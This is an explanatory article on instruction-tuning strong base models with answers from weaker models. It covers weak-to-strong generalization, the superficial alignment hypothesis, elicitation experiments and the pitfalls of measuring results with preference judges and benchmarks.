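# Instruction-tuning strong base models on answers written by weaker models

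## Strong students, weak teachers and how success is measured

Developers build an AI assistant such as ChatGPT in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model has learned facts, languages, some arithmetic and a good deal of programming, but developers have not yet trained it to answer requests. Later stages turn it into an assistant. The simplest is instruction tuning, in which developers continue training the model on example requests paired with good answers.

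People wrote many of the early answers used for instruction tuning, and strong chatbots have since written many more. A model weaker than the one being trained can also write them. If the base model has a latent ability, meaning something it can do under the right prompt or after light training but does not do by default, a mediocre example may be enough to get the model to use it. Researchers call this elicitation. A mediocre teacher is a poor choice if the examples have to teach the ability from nothing.

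### What a base model does with a question

GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, summarize and answer questions, but users often couldn't get it to do these things simply by asking. OpenAI researcher Jan Leike told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well produce more requests of the same kind, about climate change or the big bang. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage. On a webpage, such a request could easily be one item in a list of exercises. In a more everyday example from Xiao and Zhu's *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026), a user pastes in an article and asks for a three-sentence summary, and the base model probably just continues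 the article.

The model may still have the ability. A user can often draw it out by arranging the text so that a good answer is the most likely continuation, for instance by putting a few solved examples before the new problem. This is called few-shot prompting, and it doesn't change the model.

### How instruction tuning works

The training data consists of demonstrations, each an instruction paired with an example answer. In one of Xiao and Zhu's demonstrations, the instruction is to identify the sentiment of a glowing restaurant review, and the answer is the single word "Positive". Other demonstrations are paragraphs long. To train InstructGPT, the tuned successor to GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built a set of about 13,000 training prompts with human-written answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

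The training itself differs little from pretraining. The developers join instruction and answer into one sequence and run the model over it. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The developers ignore its predictions for the instruction and score only its predictions for the answer. With x for the instruction, y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer and θ for the model's parameters, the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer given the instruction:

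L(θ) = − [ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

An optimizer then nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers this number, and the process repeats over the whole dataset, often several times.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Using natural logarithms, they contribute about 0.7, 0.2 and 2.3 to the loss. The third token accounts for most of the total, so training has the most effect on the token the model was least likely to write. This is desirable if an expert wrote the answer, but if a weaker model wrote it, the unlikely token may be a mistake. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens, not on whether they are correct, so it treats both cases the same way.

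A low loss is also an imperfect sign of a good assistant. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models' loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the demonstrations, a sign of overfitting. They still trained for 16 passes because human raters preferred the results.

Those raters put plain GPT-3 last. GPT-3 with a well-crafted few-shot prompt did better, GPT-3 trained on demonstrations did better still, and the versions that were then trained with reinforcement learning on human comparisons did best. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI interpreted the whole procedure as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a later, stronger version of this idea.

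### Why anyone would use a weak teacher

One reason to use weaker teachers, as Xiao and Zhu point out, is that a developer whose model is already among the best has no better model to ask for answers. Even human experts find some answers hard to write or check, and Xiao and Zhu give the example of finding every inconsistency in an extremely long document.

A concern about future AI systems has driven most of the research. Human demonstrations work well as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but if AI systems come to surpass people at some task, the people writing examples will be the weaker party. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of complicated code, which no human supervisor could reliably judge. Nobody can run that experiment properly before such a system exists, so the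 paper proposes an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor.

The OpenAI team first trained a small pretrained model, the weak teacher, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger base model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels, including the errors. Finally, they trained the same large base model on correct labels and used its score as the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do with error-free supervision. The teachers and students all came from the GPT-4 family of models, which spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

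The choice of tasks matters when applying the results to instruction tuning. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets that they converted to two-way classification, chess puzzles where the model had to give the best first move, and a dataset of human choices between chatbot replies, where the model had to predict the choice. Depending on the task, the teacher provides only a yes or no, a move, or a preference.

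An answer to an open-ended request combines style, facts, reasoning and errors in the same tokens, and the loss treats all of them as targets. For example, a weak model might explain the phases of the Moon in a friendly tone, with a clear opening and a sensible order, but wrongly attribute them to the Earth's shadow. Only the presentation is worth copying, but the student is trained on the false explanation too. Burns and colleagues left "complicated generative tasks" to future work. They came close in one experiment, where they trained the student on the text of chatbot replies before teaching it to compare them, and this improved the results. But some of those replies may have come from humans or stronger models, and they also left a version with replies only from weaker models to future work.

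The analogy has another weakness, which they call pretraining leakage. Today's base models have read a great deal of text by people who perform at the level of the ceiling, so the ability a weak teacher must elicit already appears in the training data. A system that surpassed everyone would have no such text to learn from, so its abilities might be harder to elicit. Success with today's models could therefore overstate how well weak teachers would work with such a system, though it would still be useful to a developer tuning a model now.

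### How much of the gap a student recovers

To put a number on success, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, or 100%. With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, plain training on the teacher's labels typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks. On chess, students of the smallest teachers recovered close to none of it, and on predicting human choices between replies, students usually recovered around 10%. Xiao and Zhu's textbook cites a figure of around 0.8 for the language tasks, but that result used an extra loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions. Their version of the formula also rounds negative values up to zero, so a student that ended up worse than its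 teacher gets the same score as one that matched it.

The measure has a more serious gap. It compares the student with the teacher and with the ceiling, and leaves out what the strong model could do before anyone trained it on weak answers. That missing number is the prompted baseline, the strong model's score with a good prompt and no such training. Take an invented test on which the teacher scores 40, the prompted baseline is 55 and the ceiling is 70:

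| | Score | Gap recovered | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 40 | 0% | −15 |
| Student B | 50 | 33% | −5 |
| Strong model, prompted only | 55 | 50% | 0 |
| Student A | 58 | 60% | +3 |
| Strong ceiling | 70 | 100% | +15 |

Student A recovers 60% of the gap, but the strong model would have recovered 50% with a prompt and no training, so the weak teacher's answers added only 3 points. Student B recovers 33% of the gap, yet it scores 5 points lower than the prompted model. To test whether weak demonstrations bring out ability that prompting alone does not, the relevant range is from 55, the prompted model's score, to 70. Student A covers a fifth of that range, and student B scores below it.

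Burns and colleagues checked for this problem by testing prompting on seven of their language tasks. It worked badly for most model sizes but improved sharply with scale. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labeled examples rivaled full training on many of the tasks. A high recovery figure for a very large student may therefore mostly show that the knowledge was easy to elicit. They also tried prompts whose five labels came from the weak teacher. For the largest students, these prompts did at least as well as plain training on the weak labels, although training with the added confidence term generally did better than prompting. They conjecture that pretraining leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of training, in which case the prompting baseline would be lower on tasks that nobody has written about online.

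Both reference points also depend partly on the experimenter's choices. A poor prompt lowers the baseline, which makes any training look better. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt only 71% of the time. If the "high-quality" answers used to set the ceiling are mediocre, the ceiling falls too. Lowering it from 70 to 64 raises student A's recovery from 60% to 75%, even though student A hasn't changed.

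### Why ratings and right answers can disagree

Researchers commonly score models that write open-ended answers in two ways. The first is to ask a judge which of two answers is better. AlpacaEval 2 does this on 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the model to beat. The score is how often a model's answer wins, corrected for length (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). The second way is to ask questions with known answers. MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, and researchers usually score it by the final number.

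The same model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, because a judge responds to an answer's style as well as its content. Length alone can change the score substantially. Dubois and colleagues asked one version of GPT-4 either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a statistical model of the judge's choices, with one term for the difference in length, and then sets that term to zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction covers only length, so tone and layout still affect the win rate.

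*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that style counts for a lot on a similar benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto. The researchers altered every answer from one well-rated model and had an AI judge score the answers again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. In a comparison of rankings of eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto's scores correlated at 0.81 with votes by human users but at only 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of tests that have checkable answers. These correlations are rough because they rest on only eight models, and the judge in the sarcasm experiment was a small model, GPT-4o mini. Still, a student that has learned a pleasant style and some false beliefs from a weak teacher could rise on a benchmark like this.

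Both human and AI judges can be swayed by how an answer looks. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges favored answers with markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points) far more than two human annotators did on the same 30 pairs. But in *DSArena* (2026), a comparison of AI agents that write data-analysis reports, people were swayed more. In the 37 cases where the better-looking report was less correct, human users picked the more correct report 40.5% of the time, against 67.6% to 78.4% for three AI judges. The sample is small, however, and the AI judges also supplied the verdicts on correctness, which biases the comparison in their favor.

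Tests with checkable answers avoid most of this, and they can reveal losses that raters miss. Raters strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even though the reinforcement learning stage had lowered its scores on some public tests. Ouyang and colleagues largely reversed that drop by mixing pretraining text back in. But scores on checkable tests also depend on the form of the answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to write out its working on GSM8K, it solved 20.6% of the problems, compared with 5.2% when they trained it to give the final number straight away. A weak teacher whose demonstrations show the steps might therefore raise a student's GSM8K score considerably, even if the teacher's arithmetic is often wrong.

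## The superficial alignment hypothesis and the argument for weak teachers

In *LIMA*, a team led from Meta AI (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generalized OpenAI's idea that tuning "unlocks" existing abilities and designed an experiment around it. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (instruction tuning and the reinforcement learning that often follows it) only teaches the model which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. They reasoned that if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

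### A thousand demonstrations

The researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, choosing highly rated questions and dropping answers that were too short, too long or written in the first person. Another 200 were wikiHow articles, with the title as the request, and 150 were stories and poems that Reddit users had written in reply to a prompt. Fifty came from an existing collection of language tasks such as summarization. The researchers wrote the last 200 answers themselves, in a uniform and helpful tone. They then trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on this set with the standard loss and no reinforcement learning.

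Crowd workers compared two models' answers to each of 300 test requests and chose the better one or called it a tie. The researchers' model, LIMA, did at least as well as GPT-4 in 43% of cases, Claude in 46%, Google's Bard in 58% and OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65%. It also tended to beat the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written demonstrations. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they rated 25 as excellent and failed 6.

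These percentages include ties, so people still preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. LIMA's result was still striking for a model trained on a thousand examples without human feedback, and Zhou and colleagues took it as strong support for their hypothesis. The result directly shows that a thousand good demonstrations can produce answers people like. Preference votes can't show whether LIMA made full use of its base model's abilities.

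### From the hypothesis to weak teachers

The case for training a strong base model on a weaker model's answers builds on this hypothesis. It has four premises:

1. The strong base model already has the ability.
2. What it lacks is knowledge of the kind of answer wanted, and a little training supplies that.
3. A weak teacher's answers show that kind of answer well enough.
4. Training on those answers leaves the student using its own knowledge, not the teacher's.

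If all four hold, the teacher's mistakes hardly matter. The student learns from the teacher's answers to explain things clearly and in a sensible order, but the content of its explanations comes from what it learned in pretraining.

The superficial alignment hypothesis supports only the first two premises. It doesn't specify how good the demonstrations have to be, and LIMA's came from careful people and the best-rated answers on well-moderated websites. It also doesn't cover what a student does with false content. Even if all knowledge comes from pretraining, a student could still repeat the teacher's claim that the Earth's shadow causes the phases of the Moon. The student may have learned the right explanation in pretraining and then learned from the demonstrations that its developers want answers like the wrong one.

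Either of the first two premises can also be false on its own. A base model might lack the ability, or it might have the ability but need far more than a little training to use it reliably. Much of the disagreement over the hypothesis comes from confusing these two possibilities.

### Prompting base models into assistants

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied what a base model can already do without tuning. They first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had the tuned model Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 requests. At every position in each answer, they gave the base version of Llama-2 the preceding text and ranked its candidates for the next token. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tuned model's tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic,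 such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of refusals. The models disagreed most near the start of an answer, and the base model also ranked most of the words that carried facts first.

These figures overstate how well the base model would do on its own, because at each position it continues an answer the tuned model has written so far. A few tokens can also decide whether an answer is right. Lin and colleagues found that 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices in the pairs of models they compared. At that rate, the base model would probably have written something else in 10 to 14 places in a 200-token answer.

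Their second experiment did without the tuned model. They wrote a prompt of 1,011 tokens with a description of a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three sample requests and answers. Each sample answer opens in an engaging way, gives its details (in a numbered list where that suits) and ends with a short summary. They put this prompt, which they call URIAL, in front of every request to a base model. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored a separate set for safety. The averages were:

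| Base model | Plain template, no examples | URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, a prompt alone did slightly better than the developers' own tuning. This is probably due in part to the layout of the sample answers, which is of a kind that AI judges tend to reward. But the factuality score rose too, and tuning seems to have done harm in at least one case. With the prompt, Mistral-7B correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the tuned version answered that it had not. Lin and colleagues accept that the open models they tested were weak at mathematics and coding, with or without their prompt, and write that tuning may still be necessary there.

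For mathematics, a much shorter prompt worked on newer models. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the two tokens were a full stop with a blank line after it, and the word "Okay". These tokens raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B went from 72% to 87% when its answers began with "Alright" and a comma.

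The researchers found these openings without an answer key. They listed 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write, had it attempt 30 training problems 16 times with each one, and kept the opening after which its final answers agreed most often. They also checked whether longer answers alone explained the gain, and found that some other openings produced answers twice as long but scored worse than no fixed opening. Reinforcement learning seems to have worked largely by making the good openings more common. It raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and after the first two tokens the base and trained models mostly agreed on how to continue the same text.

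This is strong evidence that these models already had the ability and needed only a little help to use it. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) provide broader but weaker support in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They instruction-tuned 90 models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families and found that a tuned model's score on a task correlated significantly with its base model's score when the prompt included a few solved examples. The correlation suggests that a base model's weaknesses tend to survive instruction tuning, but it doesn't rule out that tuning adds something, and the tasks in the tuning data also affected the results.

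### Mathematics scores before and after tuning

If tuning adds little ability, base models should score about as well as tuned ones on tests with right answers. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) evaluated 16 models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, in pairs of base and tuned versions. They gave each model 20 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure known as pass@20.

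On GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt, the large base models scored slightly higher than their tuned versions. The base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% of the problems and the tuned version 91.5%. For Kimi K2, the largest model in the comparison, the scores were 97.9% and 95.8%. Tuning made more difference on MATH-500, which is harder. The two versions of Kimi K2 scored almost the same, 93.8% for the base model and 94.2% for the tuned one, but tuning raised Llama 3 70B from 52.6% to 59.8% and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 29.0% to 67.2%.

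Pass@20 is a sensible measure of whether a model has an ability, but a poor measure of what a user gets, because a user usually sees one attempt and may not be able to tell a right answer from 19 wrong ones. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers started the base models' attempts from different first tokens but used ordinary random sampling for the tuned models. This may have helped the base models considerably, since Wang and colleagues' results show how much the first tokens can matter. The results also depended on the automatic grader. With one grader, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version on MATH-500, and with another it scored only 0.8 points higher. The paper also reports large leads for base models on a test of medical calculations, but it gives two unrelated 3-billion-parameter base models the same score in six of seven categories,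 which looks like a mistake.

The results therefore support the first premise for large models, though the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. They do not settle the question for small models, because tuning may have taught the small Llama model new mathematics, or it may have made the model much more likely to produce solutions it had previously reached less than once in 20 attempts.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the two kinds of gain inside the model. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final output layer turns the result into a probability for each possible next token. The researchers trained only the output layer of the base Llama-2 to match the predictions of Llama-2-chat, and kept the other layers frozen. The resulting model can choose different words, but its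 inner layers process any given text exactly as the base model's do. They call its gains over the base model "superficial knowledge".

The hybrid matched the tuned model on tests of harmful and toxic answers. It recovered an average of 78% of the tuned model's gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 58% on grade-school mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 3.7% on the mathematics test before any training, 14.0% with a retrained output layer and 23.0% with full tuning. In one example, both models set out the cost of a bakery order step by step in much the same way, but the hybrid added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894, while the tuned model got the correct total of 694.

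Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning is partly superficial and partly deeper, since arithmetic needs the inner layers. That seems right, but a change in the inner layers isn't necessarily a new ability. For example, starting an answer with "Okay" changes what every inner layer computes from then on without teaching the model any mathematics. So the 42% of the gain that the hybrid missed may include elicitation as well as teaching.

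### Where more examples keep helping

If a little training were enough, scores should level off after a small number of demonstrations. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama and Mistral base models on increasingly large sets of demonstrations for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising. They followed a power law,

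P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D is the number of demonstrations and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, for example, ten times as many demonstrations would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Most of the improvement in format came with the first 100 demonstrations, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors of reasoning and calculation kept falling as the training set grew. They also trained Llama-3 8B separately on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and on 1,000 demonstrations from GSM8K. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24% of the time. This weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, which came from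 preference votes.

This is weaker evidence against the premise that the base model already has the ability. A thousand word problems seem unlikely to have taught an 8-billion-parameter model arithmetic from nothing. But the model did see a kind of answer that suits such problems, a chain of small questions, each with its own answer, and Cobbe and colleagues had already found that writing out the working makes a large difference on GSM8K. The "kind of answer wanted" therefore covers more than a friendly tone, and demonstrations that suit a chat about travel plans may not suit mathematics.

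The steady rise after the first thousand examples is harder to explain away. The model could be learning a new skill, or gradually getting better at one that the base model already had but used unreliably. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. It would help to count the problems each version can solve at least once in, say, 100 attempts. If that number stayed flat while ordinary accuracy rose, the extra demonstrations would mostly be making the model more reliable.

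Raghavendra and colleagues also argue that tuning helps a model take in facts it has never seen. To test this, they collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's stated cutoff in March 2023. Before seeing any of the news, the base model answered 8% of direct questions about the events correctly. A version tuned on multi-step questions, with no information about the events, answered 32% correctly. The researchers rightly treat both scores as poor, but it is odd that the second is four times the first. Perhaps the tuned model was better at guessing, or some of the facts were in its pretraining data after all. Neither explanation requires tuning to have added knowledge, so this part of the experiment fits elicitation quite well.

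Other experiments give a rough estimate of how far elicitation might go. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that fine-tunes a base model on labels it generated itself, without outside supervision. This worked as well as training on correct labels for judging solutions to GSM8K problems, judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods came close on the same data. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. Their best simple training method had the model label the data, made the labels logically consistent, and repeated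 this during training. It recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels.

This worked with about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points, but the model's own labels mostly brought no further gain, and in some runs accuracy collapsed to 50–55%, close to guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger training runs probably teach the model something new, whereas small ones only bring out what it already knows. The collapse suggests a second cause, since it would lower accuracy even if there were nothing new to learn. But when the researchers prevented the collapse by generating the labels once and keeping them fixed, the larger dataset still didn't help, so their explanation is probably at least partly right.

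Only two of the datasets were large enough for this comparison, and in both the model only had to judge text, not write it. A random label is also less harmful than a bad demonstration, because it is a single word with no false explanation attached. Still, with a couple of thousand examples, label quality made surprisingly little difference. If models do start to learn content from larger datasets, a developer who uses tens of thousands of weak answers should expect the student to absorb more of what those answers say, including the mistakes.

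### Measuring how much a model has to be told

Critics and defenders of the hypothesis have often disagreed because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition based on the length of computer programs. In their framework, a task consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule that scores an output for a given input. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A program's score on a task is its average score over inputs drawn from the distribution.

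The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Such a program has to contain everything it uses. To solve word problems 90% of the time, it would need rules for English, for planning and for arithmetic, and would presumably be very long. The second quantity lets the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

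C(T at δ, given θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The information a model contains about a task is the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks of practical interest are complex without the pretrained model, but short programs that use the model can score highly on them.

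Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that reaches the target score gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs in three ways. The shortest mostly consisted of a prompt with a few examples. Longer ones contained a set of training examples and code to fine-tune the model on them. The longest stored an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The researchers compressed the prompts and training examples using the model's own predictions, so that a token with probability p took up about −log₂ p bits. This is the loss used in instruction tuning, measured in a different unit. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 take up about 1, 0.3 and 3.3 bits. Examples therefore add less to the program's length when the base model already gives them high probability.

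Some of the programs were very short. Without adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. One of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one ImageNet photo, raised it to 78.4%. Pretraining the same models had used terabytes of text.

The smaller models needed longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo 3 7B took about 0.6 megabytes on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions that a computer can check. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed about 6.2 gigabytes on GSM8K, which is roughly 16 bits per parameter, or the size of a whole new copy of the model. After the developers' own post-training (instruction tuning and whatever else follows pretraining), SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and for both models programs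 longer than about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, hardly helped. But the post-training data for both models included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval, so part of this effect may come from direct practice on the tests.

The researchers use this definition to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. One score on a task can be easy to reach and a higher one very hard, so a model can score well after very little data and still keep improving with more. For example, even the researchers' largest programs could not raise Olmo 3 32B's score much beyond 78.4%. In response to Chen and colleagues, they show that retraining only the output layer produces longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives, and they see no reason to count only this kind of change as superficial.

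The reply to the first criticism partly concedes it. LIMA's hypothesis encouraged the idea that a small set of examples is sufficient, while the new version claims only that a small set goes a long way. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program, or how high a score, should count as superficial, so their definition gives a curve relating program length to score rather than a yes-or-no answer. Their results also show that post-training still does a great deal. It reduces the adaptation needed for the same performance from megabytes or gigabytes to about a kilobyte, which is much of what developers want from it.

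Another limit, more important for weak teachers, is that the researchers measure only the finished program and not the work of finding it. They built their programs from good training data for each task and searched over many settings. A 4,358-bit program works, which shows that the base model was missing very little information. This doesn't show that a weaker model could supply that information, because a program built from the weaker model's answers would include its errors too.

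### Chatbot text in pretraining data

The studies discussed so far treat a base model as one that has never been trained as an assistant, which is doubtful for recent models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding prompt and checked whether each reply attempted an answer or continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% across five tests when given the bare question, but 23.8% when also given four solved examples. This is odd behavior for a base model, since GPT-3 often responded to a bare request with more requests. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the models on questions joined to their answers, which would make the models resemble instruction-tuned ones from the start.

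According to *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), Qwen2.5's technical report describes pretraining data that mixed web text with question-answer pairs written by instruction-tuned Qwen2 models. The 2025 paper's method of training without answer keys worked on Qwen2.5 base models but failed on Llama 3 base models, whose answers varied too much between attempts. The paper gives the difference in pretraining data as a likely reason.

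A developer can also train on chatbot text unintentionally. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states in its appendix that DeepSeek pretrained its V3 base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that the company acknowledged this to the paper's referees, and that the same is true of most other large language models.

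Wang and colleagues then changed the training data. Olmo-3-7B's mid-training, a late phase of pretraining, had included synthetic reasoning traces (model-written solutions that work through a problem), and 83% of these began with "Okay". The researchers repeated a shortened version of this phase with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". In the unedited run, starting an answer with "Chicken" gave 2.4% on MATH-500, and in one case the model made up a problem about chicken nuggets. In the edited run it gave 37.2%, about the same as "Okay". The word works as a cue because of the text that followed it in training. But "Okay" still worked in the edited run, and it had already improved accuracy before mid-training began, so the "Okay" traces can't be the only source of the effect.

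This weakens some of the evidence for the first premise more than the rest. Meta released the original LLaMA, LIMA's base model, in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT, and Llama-2 that July, so neither can have been trained on much chatbot text. With these models, a few demonstrations or a good prompt mostly improved the style and organization of answers, as rated by people or by GPT-4. They helped less in mathematics. When Chen and colleagues tried the URIAL prompt on Llama-2, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%, and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 6.6% to 17.7%. The prompt contains no worked mathematics, however, and a better one might have done more. The most impressive demonstrations of latent reasoning come from recent models, which are the most likely to have been trained on an assistant's worked solutions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoided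 part of this problem by taking most of their base models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, although the web text in that stage may also contain chatbot answers.

A developer tuning one of these models does not need to care where its abilities came from, but someone interpreting an experiment with a weak teacher does. If the student outperforms its teacher, it may have drawn on raw knowledge from pretraining, as the argument assumes, or on a stronger chatbot's answers that were already in its pretraining data.

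## How good a demonstration has to be

The third premise is that a weak teacher's answers are good enough to show the student what kind of answer its developers want. These answers have predictable flaws: they may miss the point of an instruction, cover only a narrow range of requests, or contain factual and arithmetic errors. Researchers have deliberately built training sets with similar flaws to see what a student still learns from them.

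### Answers without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) first trained the base model Llama-2-7B on only the answers from LIMA's demonstrations. The training data included good recipes and explanations, but not the requests they answered. In a blog post of the same title, Hewitt recalls expecting this "response tuning" to produce nonsense.

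The researchers compared the resulting model with a second Llama-2-7B trained on the complete demonstrations. An AI judge picked the better answer to each AlpacaEval instruction, with the usual correction for answer length, so a win rate of 50% would mean the two models were equally good. The untuned base model had a win rate of 2.4%, and the model trained only on answers had one of 43.3%. For OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%.

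About a tenth of LIMA's answers open by restating the question, so the training data could still have included some information about the instructions. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite those answers without the restatement, and OLMo's score hardly changed.

The base model seems to have already learned which answers fit which instructions. Given an instruction, the base Llama-2-7B assigned the real answer a higher probability than the answer to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned version. But a base model assigns a still higher probability to other kinds of text, such as another question. Training on answers makes answers in general more likely, and what the model learned in pretraining then favors the one that fits.

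So a student doesn't need demonstrations to learn which answers go with which instructions. This is encouraging for the use of weak teachers, but leaving out an instruction is a milder flaw than misunderstanding it. A teacher that often answers the wrong question might teach the student to do the same, which this experiment doesn't test.

### Training on a single task

Hewitt and colleagues then put the instructions back but trained each model on only one kind of task. The table gives each model's win rate against the version trained on LIMA's complete demonstrations.

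| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poems, but in its detailed results that is the figure for mathematics.)

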